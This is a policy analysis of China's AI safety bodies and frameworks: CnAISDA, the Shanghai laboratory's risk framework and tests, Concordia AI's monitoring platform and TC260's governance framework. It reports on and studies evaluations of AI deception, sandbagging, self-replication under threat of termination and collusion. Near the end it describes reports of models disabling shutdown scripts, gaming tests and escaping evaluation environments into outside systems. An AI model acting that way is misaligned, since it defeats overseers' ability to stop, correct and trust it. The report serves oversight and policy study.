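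Testing is the largest practical difference. In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The minister responsible said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. No comparable test in CnAISDA's own name is publicly known.

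When they were founded, neither the British nor the American institute had the legal power to make a developer hand over a model. China's registration of chatbots already gives the state the access that a safety institute would want, but that access belongs to CAC, which is not part of CnAISDA.

### The founding initiative

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals. They cover a global governance framework centred on the United Nations, joint action against misuse, agreement on severe risks, information sharing, cooperation on safety technology, and help for developing countries. The safety institutes would support the UN by sharing good practice and discussing common risks.

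CnAISDA's strongest proposal is on severe risks. The English version calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also includes red lines and existential risks, but it refers only to "early warning" (预警), not thresholds. The difference may matter because the Seoul Commitments included thresholds and the Chinese companies' commitments did not. However, a translator may have used the word because foreign readers would expect it.

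The initiative also says that the international community should have the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open source, since nobody can recall open weights, and the initiative does not mention the problem. It also does not commit CnAISDA to any test, budget or date, so judged by what it requires the association to spend or give up, it is a statement of concern.

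The speeches at the launch were more cautious than the initiative. According to the organisers' summary, Yao spoke of risks in general terms, and other Chinese speakers described legislation, technical standards and the use of AI in farming, business and health care. Two foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, gave the plainest warnings about loss of control. Cass-Beggs argued that the UN could do only a limited amount about such extreme risks, and that managing them depends more on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology.

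### The Shanghai conferences of 2025 and 2026

CnAISDA's first large public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, said there that the member institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support, which no official had publicly confirmed before. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's speech makes that more likely, but it does not settle who, if anyone, gives CnAISDA instructions.

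Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the plenary that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu's remarks carry some weight because CAICT has a role in testing and standards. Foreign speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The panels discussed topics such as technical verification, or ways to check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI.

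The plenary's most concrete result was the revised version of the companies' commitments. Concordia AI's account lists Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An Xin and ZTE as the five companies that had joined the original 17 signatories. They make phones, security products and telecoms equipment. Moonshot and StepFun, the two leading model developers missing from the December list, had not joined, so CnAISDA's backing was apparently not enough to bring in the most important absentees.

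A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the organisers' account by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, describes a more technical discussion than the one in Paris. Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", and reported a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability.

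The members did all of this work, while CnAISDA held the event and promised to keep advancing research on safety evaluation and standards. The topics for open discussion included the position and role of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that this was still unsettled 17 months after the launch. The organisers listed the same eight founders as in 2025 and mentioned no new members.

They also mentioned no agreement with a foreign institute. Other countries' institutes were signing such agreements at the time. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on testing, do joint research and support the international network, which the Australian Government (2026) now calls the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In June, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a joint statement with Germany. Chinese safety researchers' foreign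 contacts have been mainly through individual institutions. Singapore, for example, worked with BAAI on red-teaming before CnAISDA was six months old.

American policy makes such work harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid talking to BAAI, but according to AI Frontiers it will probably discourage contact, because the line between discussing AI and transferring technology is not always clear.

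### Other new bodies

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, opened in September 2024. It acts as a kind of safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models. Zeng's group has since developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests on subjects including AI agents, the use of AI in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. The institute is not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of CnAISDA's experts through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A similarly named Shanghai group, launched two months before the Beijing institute, also did not join.

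The China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body, has had an AI committee since October 2023. According to ijiwei's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, the committee's first chair was a deputy head of the national internet emergency response centre, and the vice-chairs came from BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These two CnAISDA members therefore had a formal link to cybersecurity officials before CnAISDA existed.

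Other bodies work mainly on policy and diplomacy. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) introduced a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which is to help other countries build expertise and coordinate policy. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation that grew out of an annual internet forum, has an expert committee that works on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the committee proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI.

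None of these bodies is known to have the power to stop a release, and new projects continue to appear outside them. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. The benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and false output, which are closer to CAICT's usual concerns than to Yao's.

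### Diplomatic front or working institute?

Singer and colleagues give several reasons to see CnAISDA as a diplomatic front. It brought together people and institutions that were already active, and added no visible capacity. It launched abroad and its website had no Chinese version, an odd choice for an organisation that hopes to influence Chinese developers. It also places no requirements on those developers, at a time when the leadership wanted AI to raise economic growth. They conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and describe it as the party leadership's "passport" to important conversations.

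Singer and colleagues also give reasons to expect more from CnAISDA. They think its leading figures genuinely fear catastrophe, and those figures had been warning about AI for years before CnAISDA gave them a platform. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possible loss of human control over advanced AI, but CnAISDA did a month later. Several of its members already test models. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for building systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's influence to come less from the association itself than from the political standing its members gained through its successful launch.

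These arguments are mostly about different people, since the government may have approved CnAISDA for different reasons than the scientists had for creating it. A body that began as a way into meetings can also take on other work, so what happened afterwards is better evidence. The three researchers had proposed the July 2025 conference as an early test of whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was modest. According to Concordia AI, the official summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech contained little that Li had not said the year before, and the revised company commitments did not define the frontier risks they mentioned. In October the researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that Chinese leaders were concerned about these risks.

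In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, July 2026), Paul Triolo argues that foreigners who asked where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He sees a network with a growing division of labour: the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what the international standards should be. On this view, CnAISDA is one part of a larger system, so its lack of a laboratory matters less.

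Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was more sceptical. In Graylin's account, Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter, and regulators still think first of controlling information. Loss of control is largely absent from the developers' priorities, although some safety institutions are paying it more attention. Concern about it varies even within CnAISDA. CAICT has acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but considered this unlikely in the near term and so gave the risk medium-to-low priority.

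Triolo and Graylin disagree less than they seem to, since Triolo was mostly describing the testers and Graylin the companies. The testers lack a way to make the companies cooperate. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops its own models, so rivals would have reason to hesitate before giving it theirs.

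CnAISDA could also lose its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation, then still a Chinese proposal, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded that organisation in July 2026, but they included no major Western democracy, and its programme focuses largely on helping developing countries use AI. The new organisation is poorly placed to deal with the British or American AI institute, and CnAISDA was still inviting Britons and Americans to meetings two days after the founding.

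On the evidence up to July 2026, "diplomatic front" is the more accurate description of CnAISDA, provided it does not imply that the people involved are insincere or that its members do no technical work. A national testing institute, if China creates one, seems more likely to grow out of the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, which already have staff and testing experience, than out of CnAISDA. It would still need CAC's help to get access to models before release.

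## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI risk framework

The commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 contain no risk thresholds, and CnAISDA called for red lines without defining any. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a founding member of CnAISDA, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide that defines red lines for developers of advanced general-purpose models. The laboratory also released a study that applied the guide to 18 models from China, the United States and France.

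### The six stages

The framework divides a developer's work into identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. General risk management standards, which other industries have used for decades, follow roughly the same order, but AI developers have not always done so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, found that new safety practices in frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

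At the identification stage, developers look for four kinds of risk:

- misuse, in which people outside the company exploit the model to cause harm;
- loss of control, in which the model itself tends to undermine human control;
- accidents, in which an operator makes a mistake or the model misjudges a situation, for example in critical infrastructure;
- systemic risks, which come from a mismatch between AI and a society's institutions.

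Loss of control includes a slow version, in which human oversight gradually weakens without any AI system resisting it.

Thresholds come next. A red line marks an outcome that the developer must not allow. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model reaches it has to strengthen its safety measures. To place these lines, the developer works out how the harm could come about, using three headings that the authors shorten to E-T-C:

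- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the rules that apply, the systems it connects to and the people who oversee it.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a model with the wrong goals.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, without extra safeguards, that makes the harm possible. Developers should pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that decide whether an attack succeeds.

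The same model can therefore be acceptable in one setting and not in another. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous on a bank's isolated test network than on a public website.

A red line defined by an outcome is more realistic than a limit on capability alone, but harder to check, because nobody can test for an outcome before it happens. A laboratory can measure whether a model knows how to repair a failed experiment, but it has to infer the likelihood of an attack from that result. In practice, assessment therefore relies mainly on the yellow line, which describes a concrete threat scenario that could lead to the outcome behind the red line.

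Under the framework, developers should analyse a model's risks before they build it, before they release it, and for as long as people use it. They then use the results to place the model in one of three zones. A green model is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The rule for red models resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. The December 2024 Commitments left out that promise.

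The last two stages cover safeguards and the people responsible for them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion guide for open models, summarises the main framework's current recommendations. For yellow models, developers should check customers' identities, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where customers deploy it. Inside the company, risk committees and review boards should supervise the process, with clear lines of accountability.

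### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory bases this work on a principle it calls the AI-45° Law. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer that improves both at the same pace moves along a line at 45 degrees. If capability grows faster, the developer falls below the line.

The principle is not a law of nature or a legal rule, and the angle has no exact meaning because capability and safety have no common scale. The principle also doesn't specify what a developer should do after falling below the line, since either better safeguards or slower progress in capability would bring it back. The framework specifies a firm response only for red models.

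Still, the principle that safety should keep up with capabilities can be tested against evidence. The laboratory's own tests in July 2025 suggested that safety was not keeping up, as newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

### Biological misuse as an example

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. At the first stage, the developer identifies a misuse risk, because someone outside the company might use the model to make a dangerous pathogen. The red line would be meant to prevent a biological attack made possible by the model. The yellow line would describe a plausible route to such an attack, such as a person with some laboratory training using the model to get past the steps where amateurs usually fail.

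The E-T-C analysis describes this route in more detail. Staff can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but not if anyone can download it. The threat source could be an ordinary user, a skilled programmer, a professional team or an organisation with resources like the developer's own. Tse and colleagues point out that these groups help one another, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Troubleshooting is a likely bottleneck capability, since published laboratory instructions often leave out the practical knowledge needed to make an experiment work.

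For the analysis stage, the laboratory's study tested whether models could find errors in biological laboratory protocols and answer questions that required hazardous biological or chemical knowledge. The knowledge tests also measured whether models refused inappropriate requests. By autumn 2025, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of Concordia AI's first monitoring report, four models had outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and two had done so at planning DNA cloning experiments. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests in one biology test, while 35% refused fewer than 20%.

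To place a model in a zone, the developer must look at these scores and judge whether success in a written test would help a real attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and time. If the developer decides that the model is yellow, it can block dangerous questions and answers and limit advanced biology functions to customers whose identity it has checked. A review board then decides whether these measures are good enough to release the model, and staff watch for abuse afterwards.

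Most of these measures fail when the developer publishes the weights, so the developer of an open model has to act earlier. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable defences available. A model that never learned this material is harder to retrain for misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. But a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or let it search for it.

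### The July 2025 tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), nine were American (four from Meta, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one from Google), and one was from the French company Mistral. Thirteen had open weights. The laboratory also develops models but did not include any of its own.

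The evaluation first measured the models' general abilities on 12 benchmarks, and scores varied widely. On GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks that require tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2, DeepSeek's R1 50.3 and Meta's smallest model 4.9. A model that fails at such ordinary tasks is also unlikely to manage a long cyberattack, so a green result for a weak model is little evidence of good safeguards.

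The laboratory then tested seven areas of risk.

| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking exercises; carrying out an attack from finding a flaw to exploiting it | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and troubleshooting of biological protocols | The yellow zone could not be ruled out for most models |
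| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Seeming to pursue the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
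| Self-replication | Installing a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because that risk depends on interactions among many agents in a society, and a single model's capability is not enough to assess it. None of the seven areas covers accidents, the remaining kind of risk in the framework.

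The biological and chemical result is the least certain. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for detailed threat modelling before anyone drew a stronger conclusion. A cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow in the meantime.

The persuasion result is clearer but harder to interpret, because a model that changes someone's mind in a conversation might be manipulating that person or just giving good reasons. The laboratory was particularly concerned with hidden or unfair influence, but a model's ability to persuade does not show that it would influence people in those ways.

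The laboratory had less to lose from publishing these results than the developers would have had, because it was testing other organisations' models. Still, it named the models and published their general scores, whereas CAICT left most developers anonymous in its safety benchmark that month.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 models available by the end of January, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight models from six Chinese companies. Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance were new to the list, and DeepSeek was no longer on it. The laboratory's own models were again missing.

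The researchers expanded their cyberattack test to 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new. In the separate hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium problems quickly but failed when a task required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. These results are for the models of January 2026, before the British institute tested Claude Mythos.

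Other additions covered AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Liu and colleagues studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent develops unsafe behavior as it stores memories and builds tools. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. The researchers also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that taking part made them less safe. A new self-replication test kept models under threat of termination to see whether they would copy themselves to survive.

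In an experiment on deception, the researchers retrained a model on data that included faulty examples. Even when these made up only 1–5% of the data, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects. This matters for open models because thousands of companies retrain them on data that nobody else checks.

The update also tested remedies, which the first version mostly had not. A new training method reduced models' susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62%. The researchers also had AI attackers and defenders compete over repeated rounds to harden computer systems, which helped the defenders repair more flaws.

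In Version 1.5, Liu and colleagues updated the 2025 study's assessments of cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication, but not those of collusion or biological and chemical risks. Leaving out biology and chemistry is unfortunate because those were the areas where the laboratory had been least confident that the risks were low, and models had improved since. The overview table also no longer gives a zone for each test, so readers cannot easily see which models had moved closer to a red line.

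The framework reached version 2.0 in July 2026. That month, Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported on a Shanghai forum where more than 20 experts and officials discussed risk monitoring and agents that escape control, and organisers released several AI safety reports. Version 2.0 keeps the six stages and three zones. It sets separate red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, whereas the 2025 study treated biological and chemical risks together.

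### The guide for open models

Version 2.0 assumes in many places that the developer still controls the model. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the companion guide for open weights, which goes through the six stages and changes the parts that depend on that control. The guide applies only to open models whose dangerous capabilities are close to the frontier.

The main change is a larger margin of safety. An open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model. Developers should also judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining, rather than by its behavior at release. To find out, they should retrain their own model for harmful purposes before release and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI researchers did this for biology and cyberattacks in 2025.

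The guide adds a fourth factor to E-T-C, societal resilience, or how well society can withstand harm from AI. For example, a model that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order. A model crosses a threshold when the other three factors exceed what society can withstand. Tse and colleagues want developers to decide this through an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. This makes sense as a description of risk, but it gives companies a lot of discretion. Two developers could test the same model, get the same scores and reach opposite conclusions because one trusts DNA screening more.

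The zone also determines whether and how a developer should release a model. A developer may publish the weights of a green model only if the risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. It should release a yellow model in stages, give selected researchers access or offer the model only through its own service while it considers publishing the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the only measures in the guide are ones that others would have to take, such as the websites that host copies.

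Some of the guide's advice would ease the demands on Chinese developers. It calls for the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and for lighter measures when it is well behind them, on the grounds that a weaker model adds little to what people can already do. But developers can maintain the safeguards on leading closed models and cannot do so on open ones, so even an open model that is months behind may give attackers something new. Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will cause later.

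The guide also leaves loss of control out of the list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence, but says it will be added if better evidence appears. Leaving it out is questionable because the guide stresses that nobody can recall an open model or force users to install a correction. The guide is right that this does not show that open models are more likely to resist people, but the consequences would probably be harder to contain if one did.

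### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

The laboratory's studies each assess a group of models at one point in time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI describes it as the first Chinese platform of its kind to focus on catastrophic risks.

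In each area, a model receives a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well its safeguards work. A Risk Index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety. Two models with equal knowledge of biology can therefore have very different indices if one refuses dangerous requests and the other answers them. The platform also identifies models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, which is the imbalance that the AI-45° Law is meant to prevent.

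Over the year to autumn 2025, the highest risk index recorded for any model rose in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures reflect only the riskiest model to date in each area, so a single careless release can raise them even if most developers improve.

Models' cyberattack skills grew especially fast. The best score in a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the best score in a set of hacking exercises rose from 25 to 40. Safeguards were uneven. In a test with 31 methods of tricking a model into breaking its rules, only 40% of models scored above 80, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently.

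The platform's results were unflattering to Chinese companies. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in every area. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply before falling again for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and the biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan family rose steeply. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. An organisation concerned mainly with China's image would have had little reason to publish this comparison. Concordia AI also sells advice and testing to developers, so it took some commercial risk in naming them.

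A low index is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one. The Safety Score measures safeguards in the model as released, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can remove those safeguards. Concordia AI found in 2025 that open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety. The reasoning in its later guide, however, implies that an open model is more dangerous than a closed one with the same scores.

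The loss-of-control index needs particular caution because one of its main components is MASK, which tests whether a model makes statements that contradict its beliefs. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK in 2025, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is relevant because a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions, but a model that lies in a test may still lack the ability or tendency to escape human control.

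In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know fairly well how to train a model to refuse a question about pathogens, and regulators, customers and journalists can easily check whether it does. Training a model to be honest when nobody is checking is harder, and developers face less commercial pressure to do it. The finding fits Graylin's impression that loss of control is largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities, but Concordia's platform also covers Western companies, so the problem is not limited to China.

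Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is far larger than the first year's 17–50%, and some of it may come from new tests or new scoring in version 2.0. But models also became much more capable in 2026, especially at cyberattacks, so changes in measurement probably don't explain all of it.

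### Compared with OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful comparison because earlier that year CAICT had pointed Chinese companies to OpenAI's work as a model.

| | Shanghai framework | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Yellow line and red line | "High" and "Critical" capability |
| Areas | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
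| Response at the lower threshold | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| Response at the higher threshold | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Who decides | The developer, through its own committees and review boards | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by the board |
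| Models covered | Those of any developer that chooses to use it | OpenAI's own |

The Shanghai framework and OpenAI's are similar in structure, and both treat helping people make biological weapons as a central danger. OpenAI defines its thresholds mainly by capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The Shanghai framework's thresholds also specify the setting and the attacker. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking under its framework in April 2025.

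On paper, the Shanghai framework is stricter than OpenAI's at the highest risk level, since it calls for suspension without an exception for competition. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. However, no company has to follow the Shanghai framework, which made it easier to set strict terms.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. It therefore added safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory reached a similarly uncertain conclusion that month about most of the models it tested, but no developer had to respond.

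### Who has adopted it

The Shanghai framework does not bind any company, and no company is known to have publicly adopted it. Neither the Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI is a regulator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats a framework as a company's own policy, and by that standard the Shanghai text is only a template for one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, covered twelve companies with published policies in 2025, none of them Chinese.

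Chinese institutions have not adopted the framework as a common method. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate system from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing for evaluating frontier risks. The state's own risk document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), also has its own principles for grading risks.

Companies may have internal rules that they do not publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the four companies that did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey of the nine companies in its 2026 index. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes an outside test that DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI to run, but paying for the test does not mean that DeepSeek accepted Concordia AI's thresholds.

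Z.ai, which signed the December 2024 Commitments, has come closest. Three of the eight contributors to the November 2026 guide, which includes zones and a rule for suspending releases, work there. The guide also uses Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice, so at least some of the advice matches something the company had already done.

But the guide is advice for developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to follow that advice, so it doesn't fulfil the company's Seoul promise to publish its own framework. Z.ai could fulfil that promise with a short document that adopts the guide, sets specific thresholds for its GLM models and names the people who can stop a release.

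## The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The Chinese government has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the similarly named Shanghai framework, every September since 2024. It covers risks ranging from biased training data to AI that seizes control from humans. Because the country's main AI regulator oversees the drafting, the framework is good evidence of which risks the state recognises, but weaker evidence of which ones it would spend money or slow down an industry to prevent.

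### Authors and legal force

CAC guides the work, and TC260, the standards committee under it, issues the framework. The organisation in charge of drafting has changed. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) brought together the research institutes and companies that wrote the text, according to a CAC announcement translated by Geopolitechs. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260 as the organiser, working with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre, and does not mention CNCERT.

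Developers also contribute to the framework. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. Involving developers makes companies more likely to find the text acceptable, but it also gives them a say in how the state describes the risks of their products.

The framework is guidance rather than law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, according to a state television interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, republished in Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A Chinese developer needs CAC's approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, so it has good reason to pay attention to the guidance CAC prefers.

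Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guide from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into technical standards and regulation much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

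Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risks by how capable an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards office in China, lists five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

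Labelling has progressed quickly, but it is close to CAC's traditional work of controlling online content, so standards on weapons or loss of control may not follow as quickly. The list of planned standards has also fallen behind the framework. In spring 2026, Concordia AI noted that TC260 had not yet updated the list for version 2.0, and version 3.0 came out that September.

### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

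The Chinese government's first explicit loss-of-control scenario dates from September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Press coverage of version 3.0 could give the impression that the subject was new. Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, for example, highlighted that version's warning about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control.

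The Reuters date is right. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has an entry on "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", which describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". Thorbecke does not claim that version 3.0 was the first to raise the subject, and the two articles describe different warnings, so they don't contradict each other.

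Version 1.0 contained little to address this scenario, though. TC260 listed it last of 26 risks, under ethics, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. TC260 matched only one technical measure to it, which is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help a power company switch off a faulty system, but they would be little use against a model that had already copied itself to other machines. The guidelines for developers call for regular safety tests but don't mention self-replication or power-seeking. A few months earlier, TC260 had left deception and self-improvement out of its draft standard for chatbots. It returned to the subject in this framework, which was not binding.

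Version 2.0 described a more abrupt scenario in which, according to the Reuters report, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathered resources, copied itself and sought power. Such a leap would leave regulators little time to write rules after they noticed the problem. Version 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles and added more direct measures. Sheehan and Singer cite "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of the text, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes.

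A circuit breaker works only if the AI system doesn't interfere with it, and in version 3.0 TC260 acknowledges that some systems do. A box in the text, based on industry reports, describes models that refused a user's order to stop and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example resembles a July 2026 incident recounted by Thorbecke, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

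TC260 put this box in the chapter on flaws in the models themselves, near made-up answers and weak safeguards. The framework still lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society, but it now treats some of the behaviour that could lead to it as an engineering problem in existing products. This is probably the most important change across the three versions, because an engineer can test for a disabled shutdown script but not for "self-awareness". However, the box's examples come from reports by others, and it cites no tests by the Chinese state.

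The warning that Thorbecke quoted comes from the preface to version 3.0. TC260 writes there that AI has already begun to show self-accelerating development, in which models repeatedly learn and improve themselves. It says that whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee and control needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). In 2025, TC260 had described the danger as a leap that might happen one day, rather than a trend already under way.

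| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
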